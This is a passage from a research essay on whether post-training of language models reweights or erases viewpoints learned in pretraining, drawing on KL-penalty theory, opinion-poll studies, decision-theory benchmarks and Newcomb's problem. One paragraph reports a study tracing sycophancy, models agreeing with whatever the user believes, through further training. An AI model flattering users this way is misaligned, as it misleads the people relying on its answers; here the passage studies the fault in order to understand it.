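With a KL penalty coefficient β of at least 0.04, the trained models kept the base model's log odds among equally rewarded tokens almost exactly, as the theorem predicts. Supervised fine-tuning could reach the same average reward, but the clues that affect the next token then had only 15% of their original effect on the network's choices, even though they were still 98% as readable from the network as before. Without a penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning in the simplest task settled on one token per class, whatever the clues were. For GRPO, this change began somewhere between β = 0.02 and β = 0.003.

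DPO also kept the base model's preferences here, although it damaged the contents of the sources in Arora and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be because each answer here was a single token, so pairs of answers could cover every option. Pairs of long texts leave out nearly everything a model could write.

True loss of information was rare and took 50,000 steps of training with strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter towards zero. Even then, the loss was nearly complete only for clues that affected neither the reward nor the next token, and only when training included no penalty for moving away from the base model.

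Li, Zheng and colleagues repeated the reward experiment on two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With a penalty, the log odds among equally rewarded answers moved away from their values in the base model, then returned to them. Without a penalty, the log odds grew to ten or twenty times their original size.

Multiplying the log odds and shifting them can produce the same default answer but very different responses to an added sentence. The base model's log odds for one-boxing are −0.41. Multiplying them by ten or shifting them down by 3.6 nats leaves one-boxing at about 1.7%, and a user would probably conclude that either model was a committed two-boxer. The earlier sentence about how rich one-boxers get raises the base model's log odds to +0.69. With that sentence added, the multiplied model would one-box 99.9% of the time, while the shifted model would still two-box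 95% of the time.

Work on larger sets of models also suggests that the type of training matters. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They identified the internal activity that accompanies two faults, endless repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and followed it through further training. Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the pattern of activity behind each fault. Training on a reward mostly preserved the pattern, but changed how often the model entered it or how strongly it affected the output. These results fit a reweighting account better for reward training than for supervised fine-tuning, although a fault such as repetition is much simpler than a philosophical position.

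### Changes in how a model reads its prompt

Training can also change how strongly a model responds to context in general, which affects every viewpoint at once. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how far models fall back on overall word frequency when they predict text. It compares 13 models that had extra training in reasoning or mathematics with their base models. After about 250 tokens of an encyclopedia passage, 12 of the 13 relied less on word frequency than their base models did, by 2.5% to 79%. The largest reductions came from training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

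If a similar change applied to arguments, a trained model might need fewer sentences than its base model to offset the same deficit. The fitted curve would then be steeper, even though neither the starting weights nor the contents of the viewpoints had changed.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's ability to learn from examples more on some tasks than on others. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted the values of mathematical functions from examples in the prompt. Both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO made their predictions more accurate. The gains from supervised fine-tuning suggested overfitting to the kind of function used in training, while GRPO improved accuracy about equally on both kinds tested.

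Li, Chen and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the curve-fitting test. They also gave their interval task to 14 public language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the 126 curves they measured followed the Bayesian curve for any starting weight. After three odd labels, an ideal learner shows more than 80% of the full response, even if it gives intervals a starting weight of only 0.5%. The language models showed between 9% and 43%. They reacted to the odd labels as if the threshold had moved, and didn't pick out the region that an interval would explain.

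This result shows that a weak response to evidence needn't mean a small starting weight. The same models may still treat opinions in a Bayesian way. Pretraining contains many arguments about familiar positions but few lists of labelled points with hidden intervals, so the models may never have had the right component for this task. The 14 models came from several stages of post-training, and no stage changed the basic shape of the response, so whatever makes them differ from an ideal learner was probably there before post-training began.

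### The result that would decide it for a frontier model

Arora and colleagues' comparison of a base model with its trained version only included models up to 8 billion parameters, and the controlled experiments used much smaller networks. The developer of a frontier model could run the test on the base model, the released model and the checkpoints between them. Newcomb's problem would suit the test well. The examples would be other decision problems with answers from one side, all short and similar in strength. The last question would ask for the model's own answer to a new problem. The test would also need uncontroversial tasks to measure any general change in how strongly the model responds to examples.

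Suppose the developer corrects for that general change. If the released model's curve then matches the base model's when shifted sideways, and the same shift works for several wordings of the prompt, training changed the viewpoints' weights but not their contents. If the released model's curve instead levels off at a lower ceiling, however many examples the prompt contains, training altered the viewpoint itself. To tell whether this is damage or the tilt that the theorem allows, the developer would have to check whether equally rewarded answers from that viewpoint kept their relative probabilities.

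A viewpoint that is 1,000 nats behind would produce the same curve as one that no longer exists if the curve stayed flat to the end of the longest prompt. The developer could then briefly retrain the model on two-boxing text and compare it with a control that had never been trained on any, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. Pretraining a second frontier model would be very expensive, so the control would probably have to be smaller.

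The size of the sideways shift is also evidence. For a training run with a KL penalty, the theorem predicts a shift of ln(Z1/Z2). The developer can estimate this before looking at the curves by scoring the base model's one-boxing and two-boxing answers with the reward used in training. A shift close to the prediction would be strong evidence that this stage of training amounted to conditioning, while a much larger or smaller shift would be evidence against it, even if the curves had the same shape. Outside researchers can compare the curves of any open-weight model released with its base version, but they can check the size of the shift only if the developer also publishes the reward and β.

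## What trained models do on contested questions

If post-training only reweights viewpoints, a trained model should still occasionally express minority opinions, and a modest amount of evidence should make it express them more often. Most of the data on this come from opinion polls, which record both the questions and how people's answers were divided.

### Opinion polls before and after training

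In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) posed 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. When the options form an ordered scale, a near miss lowers the score less than a distant one.

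| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The match got worse for every group in the table, but least for liberals. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so human feedback may not explain the whole gap. The post-trained model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, usually the most common opinion among liberals and moderates.

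If fine-tuning only reweights a mixture of viewpoints, a few sentences of context could cancel even a 99% probability on one viewpoint, which is a lead of only 4.6 nats in log-odds. Santurkar and colleagues tested a similar use of context on 500 contentious questions by telling models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views but still matched some groups better than others. This doesn't rule out reweighting, because a one-line description may not provide much evidence.

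The narrowing persists in later models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked it the same question 50 times for each description. All 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases, although real people who fit the same description disagree. The answers pooled over 100 descriptions had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real poll, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

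To see where this comes from, Jang and colleagues gave base and post-trained models an artificial task: choosing at random according to stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The average distance from the target probabilities rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. For OLMo-2, whose developer published every training stage, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase therefore came before reinforcement learning. However, drawing at random is a different task from holding an opinion, and Jang and colleagues did not compare the training stages on the poll questions.

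A model that always gives the same answer to one wording of a question may answer differently when the wording changes. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the description, the distance between the model's answers and the real poll results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The added variation followed real differences between Democrats and Republicans, so it wasn't just noise.

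The prompt's wording can also encourage uniform answers. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) drew 300 answers per question from Gemini 2.0 Flash and found almost no variation, but its prompt asked the model to answer "as an average adult respondent". Giving the most common answer every time is a reasonable way to follow that instruction.

### Telling a model to take the other side

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) tested how well models adapt to information in the prompt. In many of its tasks, the prompt contains several answers from one real person, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt.

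One of these tasks used the World Values Survey, an international poll. The base version of Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1% of answers correctly and the tuned version 40.4%. But the average log loss on people's actual answers rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, equivalent to the probability of the actual answer falling from 22% to under 2%. The tuned model picked the most likely option almost as well as before but gave far too little probability to the others. This pattern looks more like the result of multiplying the log odds than of shifting them.

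Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Each question was about an everyday decision and had two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

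With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics the training data left out. At first they could still answer for the other side when told to. That ability declined as training went on, and with DPO and RLHF it declined further when the KL penalty was weaker. The ability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for that side.

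Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of two answers expresses a given value, to test whether they could at least tell the two sides apart. Lowering one side's weight shouldn't affect this ability, because the question is about what a text means. But the models got worse at it at nearly the same rate as they lost the ability to switch sides, so training had evidently done more than reweight two intact viewpoints.

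A little extra training on the recognition questions reversed the damage in Llama 3.1, raising both abilities from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. The recognition prompts resemble the prompts that ask for the other side, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. There was also no control model that had never had the ability, as in the experiment with plot twists. Still, the recovery suggests that training had mostly hidden the other side.

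These runs were deliberately one-sided, while developers of real products train on many goals at once. But training models toward different targets can also make them alike. *PLURAL* (2026) used DPO to adapt models to the values of particular countries. Each model moved closer to its target, but together they kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles.

### What a list of answers can show

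Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, recovered much of the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, which makes the most typical response even more common. Asking for a distribution helps because a typical response to that request contains several jokes, not just the stock one.

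The test used poems by Tülu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on a measure of how much they differ in meaning. After preference training, poems requested directly scored 10.8%, about 24% of the base model's score, while verbalized sampling kept about 67% of it. Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities close to each state's frequency in a pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

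The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks a model to state may not matter much for variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 94% of the valid answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 1,000 answers, and 92% with verbalized sampling.

When a model lists the positions on a contested question and gives each a percentage, the list shows that the model still has information about positions other than the one it usually takes. The percentages don't measure the weights of those positions in the model's mixture. If a model that always one-boxes on Newcomb's problem gives two-boxing 55%, its list is one that a committed one-boxer who had read a survey of philosophers could also write. Asking for the list also changes the weights, since the people most likely to write a list with percentages are those who report on other people's opinions.

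Jang and colleagues found this gap between reporting and choosing. Told to choose A with a probability of 70%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 attempts, yet it described the distribution correctly when asked. On the poll questions, a single request for the distribution of public opinion produced an estimate within 0.22 of the real poll, less than half the error of the pooled answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing, simulated conversations and questions with many correct answers, so their 67% figure may not apply to opinions. For Newcomb's problem, asking for a list of complete essays would be more informative than asking for percentages. If the two-boxing essay on the list were much worse than the base model's, training would have damaged the model's ability to argue for two-boxing, not just made it do so less often.

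### How models answer Newcomb-like problems

The disagreement over Newcomb's problem reflects a wider one between theories of rational choice. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by its effects and recommends taking both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be, and recommends taking one. *Functional decision theory* also recommends taking one box, on the grounds that the predictor has in effect run the same decision procedure as the agent.

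In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on such problems, now called DTBench. The current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. One might be what causal decision theory recommends in some situation, which has a right answer even if the theory is wrong. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and are scored by which theory the answer matches.

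Oesterheld and colleagues found that attitudes differed considerably between models but were consistent across types of question. More capable models were also more likely to one-box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 has since answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. A model that does this well can presumably follow the argument for two-boxing, so if it one-boxes, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

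Informal tests suggest that nearly all major language models now one-box on Newcomb's problem. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab found this in models including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reported the same answer from all seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. Philosophers favor two-boxing by 39% to 31%.

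In the second test, the models also had to say whether their answer would change if the million were only $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box now earns $991 on average and taking both earns $1,010. The same argument that supports taking one box in the original problem therefore supports taking both here, so the switch need not reflect weak commitment. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same figures and still took one box, which is harder to reconcile with that argument.

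A single conversation can't show how consistently a model gives the same answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Even this only shows that each model probably gives other answers less than 3% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of at least 3.5 nats in favor of functional decision theory.

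These tests also can't show where the preference came from, because they only included models that had already been post-trained. Pretraining text may contain more support for one-boxing, for instance from LessWrong, an online forum whose users typically endorse it. Raters may prefer that answer, or one-boxing may be correlated with reasoning that training rewards for other reasons.

### An experiment that moved a model toward two-boxing

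*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* compares one model, Kimi K2.6, before and after further training, though K2.6 was already a finished product. The model was trained on a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

Each answer's reward was its average score against the other answers in its group. Suppose 12 of 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer then averages 0.47 points and a defecting one 1.6, so training makes defection more common. This happens even though a group that always cooperates earns more than a group that always defects. In a large group, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, regardless of how many answers cooperate. The reward therefore keeps favouring defection, the choice that causal decision theory recommends.

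After 70 steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved back. Three other questions show how much the effect depends on wording. (For the question with 20 samples, the estimated shift adds half an answer to each count to avoid dividing by zero.)

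| Question | Before | After | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour causal decision theory, given that LessWrong users one-box? | 11.8% | 25.4% | 0.9 |
| Is it irrational to cooperate with a copy? | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | about 5.7 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in this dilemma? | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | too rare to measure |

A uniform shift in log odds can't explain the difference between the first two rows. The third row is easier to reconcile with a uniform shift, because mentioning LessWrong may be strong evidence for the other side, and a shift of several nats could leave the answer too rare to appear in 20 samples. None of these questions was in the training set, so the theorem doesn't predict how their answers should change.

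When the model's reasoning led to causal decision theory, it tended to be ruder about LessWrong, both before and after training. Among answers that reached the same conclusion, training had no clear effect on tone. The overall tone got worse, probably because answers that reached causal decision theory became more common, which fits reweighting well. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest change in tone within each group, and the training was much simpler than anything a developer is likely to use on a product.

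### Answers that take no side

Developers often prefer a model that doesn't take sides. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views fairly. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one.

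A reward for balance favors a third viewpoint, that of writers who survey a debate. Suppose 5% of the base model's essays on Newcomb's problem survey the debate, and the rest split 40 to 60 as before. Balanced essays get a reward of 1, one-sided essays get 0, and β is 0.1.

| Kind of essay | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for one-boxing | 38% | 0.03% |
| Argues for two-boxing | 57% | 0.05% |
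| Surveys both sides | 5% | 99.9% |

Most of the model's essays now read as neutral reporting. The few that still take a side are split 40/60 between the two sides, as before, because the reward was the same for both.

A user who demands a one-word answer may get it from a surveyor rather than from either group of partisans. Suppose the partisans always comply and the surveyors comply only 1% of the time. The surveyors are now so common that they still supply 92% of the one-word answers. If 80% of them choose one box when pressed, the model one-boxes 77% of the time, although no rater rewarded one-boxing. A multiple-choice poll of such a model mostly measures which way its surveyors lean. Polls do seem to overcome trained reticence. Santurkar and colleagues found that models refused as little as 1–2% of the time, even though developers had encouraged them to avoid taking a stance on contentious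 issues.

*Overton pluralism* means setting out the range of defensible views in one answer, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this the goal of training. An answer can cover this range without sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that found a moderate negative correlation between scores for covering many viewpoints and political neutrality.

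Dierking and colleagues propose another option, in which answers may take sides but do so in proportions that the developer chooses. They add a second penalty, here given strength λ, on the KL divergence between the model's split and the chosen one. At the optimum, the distribution of essays within each side is the same as without the second penalty. Only the split changes:

log odds = [β × (log odds without the second penalty) + λ × (target log odds)] / (β + λ)

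Suppose raters reward one-boxing and β is 0.1. Without the second penalty, the log odds of one-boxing are 9.59, or a probability of 99.99%. Adding the second penalty, with a target of 40/60 and λ = 0.9, lowers the log odds to 0.59, or 64%. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would give the same split, but it would also weaken every other effect of the reward, such as making essays clearer. The second penalty leaves those effects at full strength within each side.

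In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a practical version of this method moved the split on one cultural value closer to its target while training pushed another value to one side. The developer still has to choose the target. For Newcomb's problem, it could be the split in the pretraining text, the split among philosophers, or an even split.

### Measuring how much evidence reverses the default

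None of these studies measured both how far post-training moves the odds on Newcomb's problem and how much evidence it takes to move them back. A developer with access to the base model could measure both.

The developer would collect short passages by two-boxers and record how many nats each one, given the passages before it, adds to the base model's log odds for two-boxing. The developer would then show the trained model more and more of these passages until it chose one box and two boxes equally often. The total number of nats at that point estimates the trained model's initial log odds against two-boxing. This works even if the default answer never varies in thousands of samples. It also suits models that reason before they answer. The probability of such a model's final word depends on the reasoning it has already written, so it is a poor measure of how likely the model was to reach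 other conclusions.

The passages should give two-boxers' answers to other problems without arguing for them, because a good argument could also sway a single one-boxing character. The developer should also count neutral answers separately, so that neutrality isn't mistaken for even odds.

Repeating the measurement with different problems and wordings would show whether training changed a general view or only one answer. The table gives invented results for a base model and three trained versions. Each number is the amount of two-boxing evidence, in nats, needed to reach even odds. A negative number means the model already favours the two-boxers' answer.

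| Framing | Base model | Reweighted by 10 nats | One-boxing character selected | Learned the answer to one puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | −0.4 | 9.6 | over 100 | over 100 |
| The same, with the options reversed | −0.6 | 9.4 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | 0.5 | 10.5 | over 100 | 0.5 |
| A medical version of the problem | −1.0 | 9.0 | over 100 | −1.0 |

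All three trained models would one-box almost every time on the original problem. Real results would be less uniform, as the shifts of 0.9 and 5.7 nats in Kimi K2.6 suggest. A model might need 10 nats in one framing and more than 100 in another. Training would then have selected a view on some problems and only reweighted the mixture on others.

A result of "over 100" would mean little if the passages had stopped adding evidence well before then. The developer could check this by filling the base model's prompt with passages that provide 50 nats of evidence for one-boxing, then adding the two-boxing passages. If the two-boxing passages outweigh that evidence in the base model, but the trained model still one-boxes after reading them, then weak passages can't explain the trained model's answer.
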